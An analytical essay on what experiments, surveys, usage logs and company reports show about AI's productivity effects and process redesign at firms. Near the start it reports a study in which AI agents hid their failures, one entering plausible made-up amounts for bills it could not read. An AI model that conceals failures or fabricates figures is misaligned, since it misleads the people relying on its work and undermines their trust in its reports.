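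The study is more informative about why checking took so long. Agents working alone succeeded much less often than people and sometimes hid their failures. One that could not read scanned bills entered plausible, made-up amounts in a spreadsheet. When both an agent and a person completed a task correctly, the agent took 88.3% less time. In one demonstration, a person found the files that an agent had failed to locate, and the agent then did the analysis. Together they took 68.7% less time than a person alone. This is a single example, but the division used the agent's speed without relying on the agent for the step it could not do.

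The agents dated from mid-2025 and ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer agents fail much less often, as rising Remote Labor Index scores show. A rough calculation shows how this could change the result. Suppose the old agents succeeded on 40% of these easier tasks, and workers redid the failures by hand. If the whole job then took 17.7% longer than doing it by hand, checking must have taken about 58% as long as the task itself (0.58 + 0.60 = 1.18). If checking took the same time with newer agents, handing over the task would be faster once they succeeded more than 58% of the time. At 80%, it would save 22% of the time, nearly as much as using AI for single steps did.

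Current agents have therefore quite likely turned the slowdown into a time saving for many tasks of this kind. But checking may take longer, because an invented amount is harder to find in a spreadsheet that is otherwise correct. If a worker has to check every bill again to be sure, even an agent that never fails will save her very little time.

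## What surveys, company accounts and usage records show

Experiments isolate the effect of AI, but each covers only a few kinds of work. Surveys are broader and mostly more recent, but even their estimates of how many firms use AI differ.

The US Census Bureau regularly surveys a large sample of businesses. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* and the GenAI Adoption Tracker report what workers say about their own AI use. The tracker's May results appear in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026).

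| Source | Who answered | Measure | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | US businesses | The business uses AI | 18% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | Senior executives in four countries | The firm uses AI | 69% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, May to June 2026 | 1,719 people at all levels, in 97 countries | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | Nearly 90% |
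| Nordqvist, May 2026 | Employed US adults aged 18 to 64 | Uses generative AI for work | 45.2% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% |
| Gallup, August 2026 | US employees | Uses AI at work every day | 16% |

The Census figure has since risen to about a quarter of businesses, Fortune reported in December 2026.

### Why the adoption figures differ

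Estimates of AI adoption vary partly because surveys word the question differently. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, cites a comparison in which 7% of US firms said they used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% reported using it when the question covered any business function. A bank whose lawyers draft contracts with a chatbot might well answer no to the narrower question and yes to the broader one.

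The measured adoption rate also depends on how much weight larger firms get. Suppose 90 firms have ten employees each and another ten have 1,000 each. If nine of the small firms and eight of the large ones use AI, then 17% of firms use it, but those firms employ 74% of the workers. In the Census survey of February 2024, the adoption rate was 5% when each business counted equally and 9% when larger employers counted for more.

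The surveys also differ in who answers them. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, which are rare in the economy as a whole. Yotzov and colleagues recruited executives by telephone, confirmed their identities and did not pay them. They cite research in which up to 80% of respondents to paid online surveys of specialised groups were impostors.

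The most important gap for company results is between using AI at all and using it a lot. According to the tracker, US workers spent 6.3% of all work hours using generative AI in May 2026 and saved 2.2% by doing so. In a 40-hour week, that saving is about 53 minutes per worker, or just under two hours per worker who uses AI. The figure for AI users is close to the later estimate for people who used Copilot in the Microsoft trial. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

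### From minutes saved to profit

In McKinsey's survey, 80% of respondents who used AI in their jobs said it had improved their productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating profit (earnings before interest and taxes). The share reporting a contribution to profit was about the same in 2025, even though the share of organisations spreading AI across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%.

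The two percentages conflict less than they seem to, because the 80% measures how common gains are, not how large. A worker who saves ten minutes a week can truthfully report an improvement.

Small time savings could still matter for profit if firms could use them. If a firm that spends half its revenue on wages and keeps a tenth as operating profit paid for 2.2% fewer hours and sold as much as before, its profit would rise by 11%, less the cost of the AI. But the firm can't stop paying an employee for 53 minutes scattered over a week. To benefit, it has to manage with fewer people or find something worthwhile for existing employees to do in that time. It could combine the minutes by reorganising work, for example, or by hiring more slowly as a department grows.

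Yotzov and colleagues found even less effect than McKinsey did. Of the executives they surveyed, 89% said AI had not changed sales per employee over the past three years, and more than 90% said it had not changed employment. These results do not necessarily conflict with McKinsey's 37%, which includes any positive contribution, however small. A firm can also raise profit without selling more per employee. For example, 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software because it could build the same thing with AI coding tools.

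The same executives, most of whom had seen no effect so far, expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. American executives expected 2.25%.

Executives' estimates of past gains also depend on how one asks. In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 finance executives. They asked directly how much AI had raised labour productivity, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. The separate answers imply a productivity gain of their own, roughly

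implied gain = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

If AI raised revenue by 0.5% and cut employment by 0.1%, the implied gain is 0.6%. The executives reported an average gain of 1.8% for 2025 when asked directly, but the implied gains were much smaller, at about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services.

Baslandze and colleagues think the likely reason is that better work may take time to bring in revenue. That is possible, but executives can also answer the direct question from impression, and those who have approved spending on AI have a reason to view its effects favorably. The implied figure is not an independent check, because it relies on the same executives' estimates of how much of the revenue was due to AI.

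Their data also suggest that many firms have not spent much on AI. More than 40% had not invested in it in 2025. Of these, 42% thought the technology too immature and 36% said their workforce was not trained to use it. The median firm had 118 employees and the median planned AI budget for 2026 was $35,000, or about $300 per employee for a firm at both medians. A few subscriptions are unlikely to change a firm's profit margin, whether or not it redesigns its processes.

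Larger companies have spent far more, but their accounts look no better. Peck reports an analysis of the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, by Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Outside the seven largest technology companies, revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat. Slok concluded that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff" to American companies outside technology.

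The data rule out a large, widespread gain that firms kept as profit. They do not show that the payoff was zero, because nobody knows what margins would have been without AI. Changes in wages, interest rates and demand could hide a gain of one or two per cent. Competition may also lead firms to pass the benefit to customers. If every bank halves its onboarding costs and passes the savings on through lower fees, margins stay flat even though the technology worked.

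### Does redesign go with profit?

The best-known statistical support for process redesign comes from the McKinsey survey. Tinkoff and colleagues define "high performers" as respondents who attribute at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit to AI and call AI's value significant. Only 92 respondents, or 6%, met this definition. Nearly three-quarters of them said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the other 1,429.

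A manager deciding whether to redesign needs the reverse figure, the share of redesigning organisations that do well. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers of respondents:

| | Redesigned workflows | Did not redesign |
|---|---|---|
| High performers | 68 | 24 |
| All others | 357 | 1,072 |
| Share who are high performers | 16% | 2% |

High performers are about seven times as common among those who redesigned as among those who did not, but about five in six of those who redesigned are not high performers. They may have made a smaller gain than the 5% threshold, or redesigned too recently to tell. Even if the association is entirely causal, fundamental redesign has usually not yet produced a gain of this size.

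There are good reasons to doubt that it is entirely causal. One is that well-run firms may do both things. Suppose redesign has no effect at all, and consider 40 well-run firms and 160 ordinary ones:

| | Redesigned | Of these, profited from AI | Did not redesign | Of these, profited from AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-run firms | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Ordinary firms | 40 | 2 | 120 | 6 |
| All firms | 70 | 17 (24%) | 130 | 11 (8%) |

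Half of the well-run firms profit whether or not they redesigned, as do 5% of the ordinary firms. Yet across the whole sample, firms that redesigned are almost three times as likely to profit, because 30 of those 70 firms are well run, compared with 10 of the 130 that did not redesign.

Purchase records suggest that selection of this kind is real. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) linked customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations, to the accounts of American public companies. The median customer had revenue of about $2.3 billion, compared with $210 million for other public companies. By 2021, before ChatGPT existed, customers had also accumulated more spending per employee on administration, sales and research. Comparing AI users with other firms would therefore attribute to the technology advantages that the users already had.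 These figures cover adoption, not redesign, but redesigning processes takes more money and management attention than buying a subscription, so selection is probably stronger among firms that redesign.

Profits from AI can also lead a firm to redesign its work. A bank whose first AI project made money can afford to rebuild a second process, and its directors are more likely to agree to it. The survey would record a profitable firm that had redesigned its work, although the profit came first.

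The same person also gives both answers. Few organisations can calculate what share of their operating profit came from AI, so many respondents must be guessing. Someone who believes AI has transformed the company will probably guess high, and will also be more willing to call the changes to its workflows fundamental. This could create an association between the two answers even if workflow changes and profit were unrelated.

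High performers also differ from other respondents in many ways besides redesign. They are twice as likely to report committed senior leaders, more than twice as likely to spend over 15% of their technology budget on AI, and more than three times as likely to use agents widely in most business functions. Redesign might work only in combination with these factors, or one of them might explain most of the high performers' results.

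Following the same organisations over time would show whether redesign came before the profit. McKinsey has 552 respondents who answered in both 2025 and 2026. If 6% of them were high performers, there would be only about 33, too few to separate the effect of redesign from the effects of everything else they do.

### Who publishes the figures

McKinsey and other firms that publish similar findings sell advice on how to reorganise companies. The co-head of one consultancy, AlixPartners, told Peck that almost every company needs a substantive transformation, which he called "a massive creator of demand". This commercial interest affects which questions a survey includes and which association appears in the summary, though it does not make McKinsey's percentages wrong.

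Gallup is a useful comparison with McKinsey because it sells management training and its main finding is that managers matter. Where employers have adopted AI, employees who feel strongly that their manager supports its use are 8.7 times as likely as others to feel strongly that it has transformed their organisation's work. This association has the same weakness as McKinsey's, since one person supplies both answers and an enthusiastic person may agree with everything. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* also links larger reported gains to technology that fits well into a firm's existing systems. People often read the McKinsey result carelessly, and an equally careless reading of this one would treat it as an argument against redesign.

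In the Deloitte poll mentioned at the start, 48% of respondents had introduced AI without redesign and 12% had redesigned at scale. This shows that redesign is uncommon, but not whether it improves results. How uncommon it is remains uncertain, because McKinsey's figures imply that about 28% of organisations using AI have fundamentally redesigned workflows. "At scale" is presumably a stricter test than "fundamentally", but neither term has a fixed meaning.

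Employee surveys support the narrower claim that assistants have mostly changed individual work. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users spend less time searching and writing, while most see no change in collaboration. The Copilot trial similarly found that users spent less time on email but just as much time in meetings.

Gallup overstates this contrast when it compares the 65% of employees who see a positive effect on their productivity with the 14% who strongly agree that AI has transformed work in their organisation. The 65% includes everyone who gave a favourable answer, while the 14% includes only those who chose the strongest one. On the productivity question, 17% chose the strongest answer, "extremely positive", which is nearly the same as the 14%.

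### Where the 95% failure rate comes from

Advocates of redesign often cite the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a 2025 report by NANDA, a project at MIT that develops infrastructure for networks of AI agents. Its researchers interviewed people at 52 organisations, collected 153 questionnaires from senior leaders at industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects.

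According to the report, 60% of organisations had evaluated an AI tool built for a particular business task, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had successfully put one into production. The 95% is therefore the share of all organisations without a success, and most of these never ran a pilot. Among all organisations that ran a pilot, the failure rate was about 75%.

Even that figure is rough. Success meant that users or executives had noticed a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so the figure depends on what the interviewees knew and chose to say. Questionnaires filled in at a conference don't give a random sample of companies, and some pilots had probably not run long enough to show an effect.

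The report also put the success rate for general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT at 40% of organisations. The comparison with the 5% is loose, because the report did not judge these assistants by their effect on company profit. At most, the 5% suggests that systems built into a firm's processes are harder to get working than tools that employees start using on their own. That is at least as much a reason for caution about redesigning processes as a reason to attempt it.

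### Pay and hours in Denmark

Government records avoid the problem of executives judging their own projects. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including accountants, software developers and customer-support staff. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and hours, then compared how pay and hours changed for users and non-users after chatbots arrived. Yotzov and colleagues summarise the effects on earnings and employment as close to zero as of 2024, both for individual workers and for whole workplaces.

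In the version published in spring 2025, the researchers found no average effect on earnings or hours and could rule out effects larger than 1%. Users reported saving about 3% of their time, so the records would have shown a change if employers had turned all of that time into higher pay or shorter hours.

But pay measures what workers receive, so an employer could have kept the whole gain as profit or used it to improve service, and the study would still have found no change in pay. Wages also adjust slowly. The workplace results are more relevant because they would have shown if a firm needed far fewer people after reorganising, but few firms had rebuilt anything around AI by 2024. The Danish records are good evidence that early assistants did not change employment or pay much, but they don't show what effect redesign would have.

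### What organisations use ChatGPT and Codex for

Software logs record what people did rather than what they remember doing. Chatterji and colleagues, all of whom work for OpenAI or were its paid contractors, used an automated classifier to sort 8.7 million ChatGPT Enterprise messages from 973 organisations into 60 kinds of task. They looked at each organisation six months after it adopted the product.

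In a given week, more than half of active users wrote documentation or technical text, and nearly half did technical digital work. Many also drafted messages, looked up facts, planned, analysed data or worked on legal questions. The mix of tasks was similar across industries. At the average organisation, engineers and other technical staff made up only about 11% of active users and executives about 9%, though some users had no usable job title on record. Use grew over time, with organisations that had joined by June 2025 generating about four times as much text in March 2026.

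This is what one would expect if firms gave everyone an assistant and let them find their own uses for it, but it doesn't prove that no processes changed. If a bank used ChatGPT at every step of onboarding, the classifier would sort the messages into categories such as legal work, research and writing, and the process would look like scattered individual use. The data also exclude software that reaches OpenAI's models directly through a programming interface, which is how a firm would often build a central agent system. The records therefore cover individual use most completely and include almost none of the activity in processes rebuilt around agents.

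Usage records for Codex come closer to showing a change in how people work. In mid-2026, almost all of OpenAI's staff used it, while Johnston and colleagues found that 17.3% of organisational users elsewhere did. Codex accounted for 99.8% of the text and code that OpenAI employees generated with Codex and ChatGPT.

In January 2026, OpenAI's legal and recruiting teams hardly used Codex. By early April it produced about a fifth of their AI output, and within another month about three-quarters. The increase came during a company-wide effort with training sessions and regular feedback. Outside customers could buy the same product, so Johnston and colleagues argue that the difference between OpenAI and those customers must come partly from access to files and systems, managers' expectations, workers' skills and arrangements for review.

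That seems right, although OpenAI is an extreme case. Its employees have no limits on use, know the models unusually well and can talk to the people who build them. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that the company is not representative. Heavy use of Codex also does not amount to process redesign, since a lawyer can run several agents on contracts that still come from the same department and go to the same approver.

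Aggregate figures can also hide how few people account for most of the use. Among legal staff at outside organisations, Codex produced 17.6% of all AI output but only 1.9% of the average user's. Roughly these figures would result if, out of 100 lawyers, 98 each generated one page with ChatGPT and two each generated about ten and a half pages with Codex. A firm that looked only at the total might wrongly conclude that agents were widely used in its legal department.

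### Why heavy use is not the same as value

The median employee in a legal role at OpenAI generated 13 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. These figures don't measure completed work, because an agent that tries four times before it succeeds generates more text than one that succeeds at once. The firm pays for all of that text, and in McKinsey's survey, a fifth of respondents said that running costs had already limited their organisation's use of AI.

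Chatterji and colleagues acknowledge that their data do not measure finished work, productivity or changes in organisational routines. Among the public companies they studied, the heaviest users had higher revenue and market value per employee, but advantages those firms already had could also explain the difference. To find out whether use creates value, a firm would have to link the usage logs to its own case records. The bank could tag each AI session with the client's file number, then compare how long files took, how many came back for correction and how many hours staff spent on them.

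AI usage can even fall when a process improves. Suppose the bank's analysts use an assistant to write every risk assessment, and the bank then finds it doesn't need the assessments. Accounts open sooner and the analysts have less to do, but the usage report shows that the department has nearly stopped using AI.

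## Company reports: client onboarding, deal review and other rebuilt processes

Usage logs show how much AI a department uses, but not which steps of a process changed or who does them now. Many people who ran these projects have described those changes to researchers or journalists. However, companies choose which projects to talk about, and their accounts often mix what an agent has done with what they expect it to do.

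### The 58 companies in Anthropic's interviews

The interviews that Anthropic published in November 2026 cover nearly 300 uses of AI at 58 of its American customers. The customers include startups, century-old manufacturers, hedge funds, law firms and trucking companies. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, the researchers chose them for range and not to represent the economy. Huxiu gives the breakdown for the uses whose results the interviewees described:

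| Reported result | Share of uses |
|---|---|
| More output, including better or new products | 55% |
| Lower costs | 19% |
| A direct benefit to employees | 7% |
| No benefit, or none that the interviewee could confirm | 19% |

Faisal reports that about half of the uses that raised output did so by speeding up or extending work the company already did. The other half improved products and services or created new ones. So roughly a quarter of all the uses sped up or extended existing work, as one would expect from assistants and simple agents in an unchanged process.

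The uses that interviewees valued most tended to come with more reorganisation. Some companies removed handoffs by merging the jobs of product manager, designer, developer and tester, so that one person could take a product from idea to release. Others removed them by combining the work of finding sales leads, selling to large accounts and looking after customers once they had signed.

Project managers at a construction company used to phone every building site each morning, collect progress reports and write them up for the client. Agents now do this, and the managers spend the time talking to clients about the project's more important problems. The client still gets a daily report, so counting reports would show no gain.

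These examples fit the common explanation well, but the link between reorganisation and value is weaker evidence than it looks. As in the McKinsey survey, the same person judged both. The companies were also all still customers. A company will probably abandon a reorganisation that is nearly worthless, but it will keep an equally poor assistant because the assistant costs little. Interviews about the uses that survive would therefore show a link between reorganisation and value even if the average reorganisation had achieved nothing. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, calls a vendor's interviews with its own customers "a signal rather than a census".

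The interviews help explain how a firm could turn scattered minutes of saved time into money, a question the surveys left open. Two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI. Most of the reductions came from companies that expected to grow without adding staff, and about a third came from companies that left jobs empty after people resigned. Only two companies described somebody losing a job because AI had eliminated the position, while ten hired more people, mainly to introduce the tools. Slower hiring lowers costs gradually, and only relative to a plan that outsiders never see, so the savings could be real and still not show up in this year's profit margin.

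### Automation from above and experiments from below

In some of the 58 companies, managers picked a process to automate, while in others employees experimented and kept what worked. The two approaches failed in different ways.

One company introduced an agent that checks documents against its approval rules. Neely writes that the company cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Huxiu describes that cut as a goal, along with doubling each reviewer's output, and adds that managers had trouble persuading reviewers to take on twice the work. Some reviewers now finish a document in two minutes, while others still take more than ten. Managers have considered giving gift cards to reviewers who speed up.

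Even if the company meets its goal, a modest gain in output per person can produce a 90% cut in planned hiring. For example, a firm with 100 reviewers that expects 20% more documents would normally plan to hire 20 people. It could hire only two if output per person rose by about 18%, because 102 people could then do the work of 120.

The uneven review times matter more. If half the reviewers take two minutes per review and the other half take ten, the slow half produces only a sixth of the output. A manager may see the slower pace as reluctance, but ten minutes could also be the time it takes to check the agent's work properly. If so, a gift card for speed would reward people for not checking.

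Projects of this kind also need help from the people they threaten, because a company automating an expert's work usually wants the expert to write the instructions, design the workflow and judge the results. One employee told the interviewers that cooperating would amount to building his own coffin. At another company, a supervisor starts the day with an AI-written report on each person's workload and error rate, and can immediately ask why someone slowed down in a particular hour. Cawley (2026), in *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks*, highlights the same finding, that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

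Employees who experiment on their own have no such objection, but they may keep the results to themselves. Two partners at a law firm called in an assistant named Mark to talk about his use of AI. He expected to lose his job, but they wanted to know how he wrote his prompts, because his AI-drafted letters were better than his colleagues'. He sees his method as his own advantage and declined to share it, so the firm can't teach it to his colleagues.

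Others hide the time they save, like the employees who walked their dogs. A private-equity manager suspected that some staff at the companies he invests in were working half days. Only 1% of the uses in the table, about three at most, gave employees more rest. The true share is probably higher, because people who have quietly kept their free time have good reason not to mention it in an interview their employer may have arranged. To that extent, the gap between personal and company gains is time that employees keep for themselves, and redesigning the process would close that part of the gap only by taking the time back.

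Five of the companies had dismissed people who firmly refused to use AI. An employee who sees this and expects a colleague's time-saving trick to lead to more work has little reason to share their own.

### Client onboarding at Goldman Sachs

Goldman Sachs has the closest real counterpart to the onboarding example. In October 2025 its chief executive, David Solomon, announced a programme called One Goldman Sachs 3.0. He described it as a multi-year effort that the bank would measure against six goals, including profitability, client experience and risk management, according to Constellation Research's *Goldman Sachs eyes next AI transformation from position of strength*. Banking Exchange's *Goldman Sachs Puts AI at Core of New Strategy* lists client onboarding first among the areas the bank considers "ripe for disruption". The bank wants to rethink how it organises teams, makes decisions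 and uses data "front to back", meaning from the staff who deal with clients to those who keep the books.

American Banker's *Goldman equips AI agents to do trade accounting, onboarding* reports that engineers from Goldman and Anthropic sat with the bank's staff, watched how they used their computers, and looked for bottlenecks. The engineers then built agents based on Claude for client onboarding and for trade accounting, which reconciles the bank's records of its trades with those of other parties.

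Much of onboarding consists of "know your customer" (KYC) checks, in which a bank confirms who a client is and who owns it. Software with fixed rules already handles most cases. Marco Argenti, Goldman's chief information officer, told American Banker that the bank still has thousands of people on this work because of the exceptions. The agents handle these exceptions, such as an identity card that is about to expire or two documents that disagree.

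| Part of the work | Before | With the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that fit the rules | Rules-based software | Rules-based software |
| Reading documents in other cases, and extracting names and owners | Staff | Agent |
| Deciding whether to ask for another document | Staff | Agent, within set limits |
| Deciding whether a co-owner, such as a spouse, needs a separate check | Staff | Agent, within set limits |
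| Final decisions, and exceptions the agent can't settle | Staff | Staff |
| Official record of the client | The bank's compliance system | The same system |

The last two rows are based on what Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told American Banker. He said Claude works alongside the authoritative systems and does not replace them.

In Argenti's description, the process keeps all its steps in the same order. Goldman studied the whole process first and talks about rethinking it, but the reported change is mostly in who does each step. That still counts as process redesign under the definition used here, although it is closer to what Deloitte calls layering than the phrase "front to back" suggests. The bank may have changed more than Argenti described.

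#### What "five to ten times the cases" would require

Argenti estimates that with agents, the same staff can take on "five to ten times the cases" or finish their work sooner. He gave no measured times, error rates or costs for onboarding. PYMNTS's *Goldman Sachs Makes AI the Centerpiece of Q3 Earnings* reports that management promised progress markers for its January earnings call.

Staff handle only the exceptions. If the agent settles 80% of those and nobody checks its work, staff have a fifth of their previous work left and can handle five times as many cases. For staff to handle ten times as many, the agent has to settle 90% of the exceptions.

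Checking lowers these figures quickly. If staff check each case the agent settles, and a check takes a tenth as long as doing the case, then

- at 80%, their work falls to 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.1 = 0.28 of what it was, so they can handle 3.6 times the cases;
- at 90%, it falls to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.19, so they can handle 5.3 times.

The remaining cases are also likely to be the difficult ones. If the last 20% take twice as long as the average exception, staff can handle only 2.5 times the cases, even with no checking. Argenti's range is therefore possible, but only if the agent rarely passes a case to staff and catching its errors takes people hardly any time.

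Bandyopadhyay explains that software can catch many errors in trade accounting without a person, because a program can compare an amount that Claude has extracted with the ledger entry. Onboarding has fewer checks of this kind. A program can confirm that a company number exists, but determining whether two relatives control a company together often requires reading several documents. The gains in trade accounting may therefore be larger, although onboarding gets more attention.

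Even if each employee handled five times as many cases, that alone would not open accounts much sooner. In the invented bank, the account would open after 28 working days instead of 30, because a file spends most of its time waiting. An agent could also shorten the wait by reading documents as they arrive. If an analyst normally takes a week to notice that a certificate has expired, an agent that asks for a new one the same morning saves five working days. This saving comes from the decision about whether to ask for another document, which looks like the least impressive entry in the table.

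#### Whether agents are easier to fool

Onboarding checks exist partly to catch people who lie. Argenti strongly disagrees with the common worry that software can't sense when something feels wrong. He argues that most successful fraud works by deceiving people, and that a person's instincts are weaker after lunch or at the end of a shift. Software can also notice very small inconsistencies. He wants to combine people's judgement with the persistence of AI.

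He is right about tired reviewers. But a thousand analysts make different mistakes, whereas copies of one agent tend to make the same one. A forger who finds a document that gets past the agent can keep using it, and the bank would not see this in its error rate on honest clients. The people in the process protect against this only if they sometimes check files the agent did not flag.

### Contracts and deal review

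Grab, the Southeast Asian ride-hailing and delivery company, has piloted AI on a small part of a deal team's work, the review of non-disclosure agreements. Forrester's *AI Reinvention Is A Race Enterprises Are Still Learning To Run* reports that AI cut the time for a first review from 60 minutes to two in a pilot on 104 agreements. Companies often sign these agreements at the start of a deal, before they show each other confidential papers.

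At Grab, the first pass through an agreement took an hour before the pilot and takes two minutes with AI. These times don't include later steps such as negotiation and signature. The legal department itself decides which terms are acceptable and which test cases the system has to pass. The central technology team supplies the security and the platform. Its engineers help a department set up the system and then hand it over, so that the central team doesn't become a bottleneck.

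Cutting each review from 60 minutes to 2 saves about 100 hours over 104 agreements. The lawyers save less if they read the agreement again afterwards. If a lawyer spends 15 minutes checking the AI's comments, the review takes 17 minutes, which is 3.5 times faster rather than 30 times. The whole deal speeds up by less, because saving 58 minutes on an agreement that normally takes five working days from arrival to signature shortens it by only about 2%.

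Another pilot, in Grab's finance department, shortened the monthly closing of the accounts by 10%. This is far less than the lawyers' 97%, but it measures a whole process, including the waiting and corrections, so a finance director can plan around it. Forrester cites both pilots in support of the view that value appears when companies transform workflows "rather than automate isolated tasks". The finance result may support that, but the lawyers' pilot concerned the first review of a standard agreement, which is an isolated task.

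Ken Wong, Grab's head of engineering, told a Forrester audience that the company had difficulty turning time saved with a tool into business value. Grab is now replacing estimates of individual productivity with before-and-after measures of each process, which the departments own.

A deal review at the investment firm in the earlier example involves much longer documents and a decision people can argue about. Reports from other companies touch on several of its steps.

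| Step | Closest report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the terms and compare them with the firm's standards | Grab's non-disclosure agreements | Pilot, with measured times |
| Build the financial case | AI-generated forecasts at one of Anthropic's 58 companies | In use, with a serious error |
| Draft legal documents | A law firm among the same 58 | In use, no figures |
| Put long agreements into a form a committee can use | Goldman Sachs, in lending | Planned |

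A chief investment officer found that the forecasts rested on outdated assumptions. Such a forecast can be correctly calculated and well presented, so a committee that reads only the finished memo is unlikely to notice the problem. In a chain of AI steps with one check at the end, this is the error most likely to get through, so the firm would benefit from having a person approve the assumptions before the AI uses them.

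Once AI could write first drafts of some documents, the law firm's junior lawyers no longer had to. But a junior who has never written such a document may not be able to tell whether the AI's version is any good. The firm now has junior and senior lawyers review and revise the AI's drafts together. This takes more of the seniors' time than the fastest arrangement would, but the firm does it to train its next seniors. Another of the 58 companies instead decided that it could do without junior analysts, now that its executives can query its database with AI. Neely objects that juniors learn when to doubt a result by writing such queries themselves and having to defend them.

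Goldman's plan comes closest to the full process. Argenti wants agents to read agreements that can run to hundreds of pages and put them into formats for an investment or credit committee. The committee would still decide, but it would save time and could perhaps look at more deals. The quality of its decisions would depend on what the agents left out. Wilmers and colleagues found that Anthropic processed more contracts as its use of agents spread, but the number of contracts doesn't measure the quality of decisions.

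### A mortgage process organised around the customer

Lendi Group, an Australian mortgage broker, went further than Goldman and rebuilt the process from the customer's side. Its system, Guardian, is a group of agents that share about 350 reusable tools. Forrester reports that parts of the process that used to take days can now take as little as ten minutes. Lendi says the system also contributed to a 25% improvement in lead conversion, the share of interested people who become customers.

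Travis Tyler, Lendi's product chief, described three choices behind the design. The company organised the work around what the customer is trying to do rather than by department. It separated decisions with one correct answer under fixed rules from conversations in which an AI model generates the wording. It also involved a person wherever the risk called for more oversight. Brokers now spend more time on relationships and judgement.

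The first choice is the hardest to copy. The invented bank organises the steps by department, while a client thinks of onboarding as one request. A process organised around that request might ask for every document at once and start the contract while the name checks are still running, even if three departments had to work on the file on the same day.

Lead conversion is a better measure than most in company accounts because it is close to revenue. If 10 of every 100 interested people used to become customers, a 25% improvement raises that to 12.5, so the company gets a quarter more business from the same advertising. Faster answers could plausibly explain the improvement, since somebody who wants a mortgage is usually talking to more than one broker and may go with the first to give a clear answer. The speed figure is weaker because "parts" and "as little as" describe the best cases, not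 the typical mortgage.

As is usual in such reports, Lendi's conversion figure came without a comparison group, and changes in interest rates or house prices can also alter how many enquiries end in a loan. Lendi could have measured the new process's effect by sending a random half of its new enquiries through the old process for a month. An online business can run such a test fairly cheaply, as the retailer's seven trials showed.

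### Companies that began with too many agents

*Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons* (Lazzaro, 2026) describes what went wrong at four companies, as the companies explained it. All four were among the highest scorers for agents in *Fortune*'s 2026 ranking of companies' use of AI. Two of them, Salesforce and Adobe, build agents into products they sell.

Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service, began with hundreds of agents for its own operations but later cut back to a few that it strongly believed would bring a specific benefit. "We chased too much all at once," said Andy White, the executive in charge. Kyndryl, which runs computer systems for other companies, counted its agents in the first year, but its chief information officer, Kim Basile, concluded that the number "wasn't telling me the true story". The company now looks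 at how work flows through a process.

By September 2026, neither executive could say how many of the company's workflows involved agents. That number is a poor measure of success, because a company can add a hundred agents that each help with one step and leave the process unchanged, with every handoff between steps still in place. Not knowing the number could still be a sign of poor control, and somebody does need a list for security.

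Salesforce's cutback is the clearest reversal among the four, but it also shows how little a reversal proves. The company withdrew most of the agents but kept using the approach, and White says agents are now at work in every department. Salesforce would therefore show up as hundreds of failures in a survey of abandoned AI projects and as a success in a survey of how widely companies use agents.

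Freeport-McMoRan, a mining company, had less room for trial and error because its systems direct machines that cost millions of dollars. It looked for high-volume work that took a lot of manual effort and relied on the kind of data that agents handle well. It is now introducing agents in about ten areas. The most notable is sales invoicing, where each invoice needs its own calculation because the price of a load depends on the by-products in it.

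In six months, Freeport's agents processed about $500 million of invoices for one product line. Bert Odinet, the chief information officer, reports significant cost savings but gives no amount. The $500 million is the value of the invoices, not the amount saved, but at that volume even small errors matter. If the agents mispriced loads by an average of 0.1% in the customers' favour, the company would lose $500,000, which could be more than it saved on clerks. Odinet says Freeport sets targets for every process it gives to agents so that it doesn't fool itself about their success. It plans to extend the invoice system to other products.

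Adobe, which makes design software, used agents to rebuild the help desk that serves its more than 30,000 employees. It decided that measuring the time taken to close a request was not enough. Toni Vanwinkle, who helps lead Adobe's AI work, wants to know what the saved time led to. For a sales team, that means asking whether the tool helped to win the client. At a help desk, an agent can close a request quickly without solving the problem. The employee then opens a second request and waits again, but the desk's average time improves and its number of closed requests goes up.

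### Uses that companies cancelled

An equipment manufacturer among Anthropic's 58 companies found that AI could easily translate its product's interface into ten languages, but it dropped the feature because it had nobody who could help customers in those languages. If the manufacturer had measured only the cost and quality of the translation, the project would have looked like a success.

Two years from now, the same manufacturer might decide differently, since AI can also answer customers' questions in other languages. The company would then have to rebuild customer support as well as the interface, and include a way to pass difficult calls to someone who can handle them. The first project failed because it did not include customer support.

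The law firm dropped its recruitment dashboard because it could buy software that did the job for $30 to $100 a month. Building its own would have saved the subscription fee, but the firm did not want its recruiting manager to also have to maintain software.

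## What a central agent needs: data, system access and permissions

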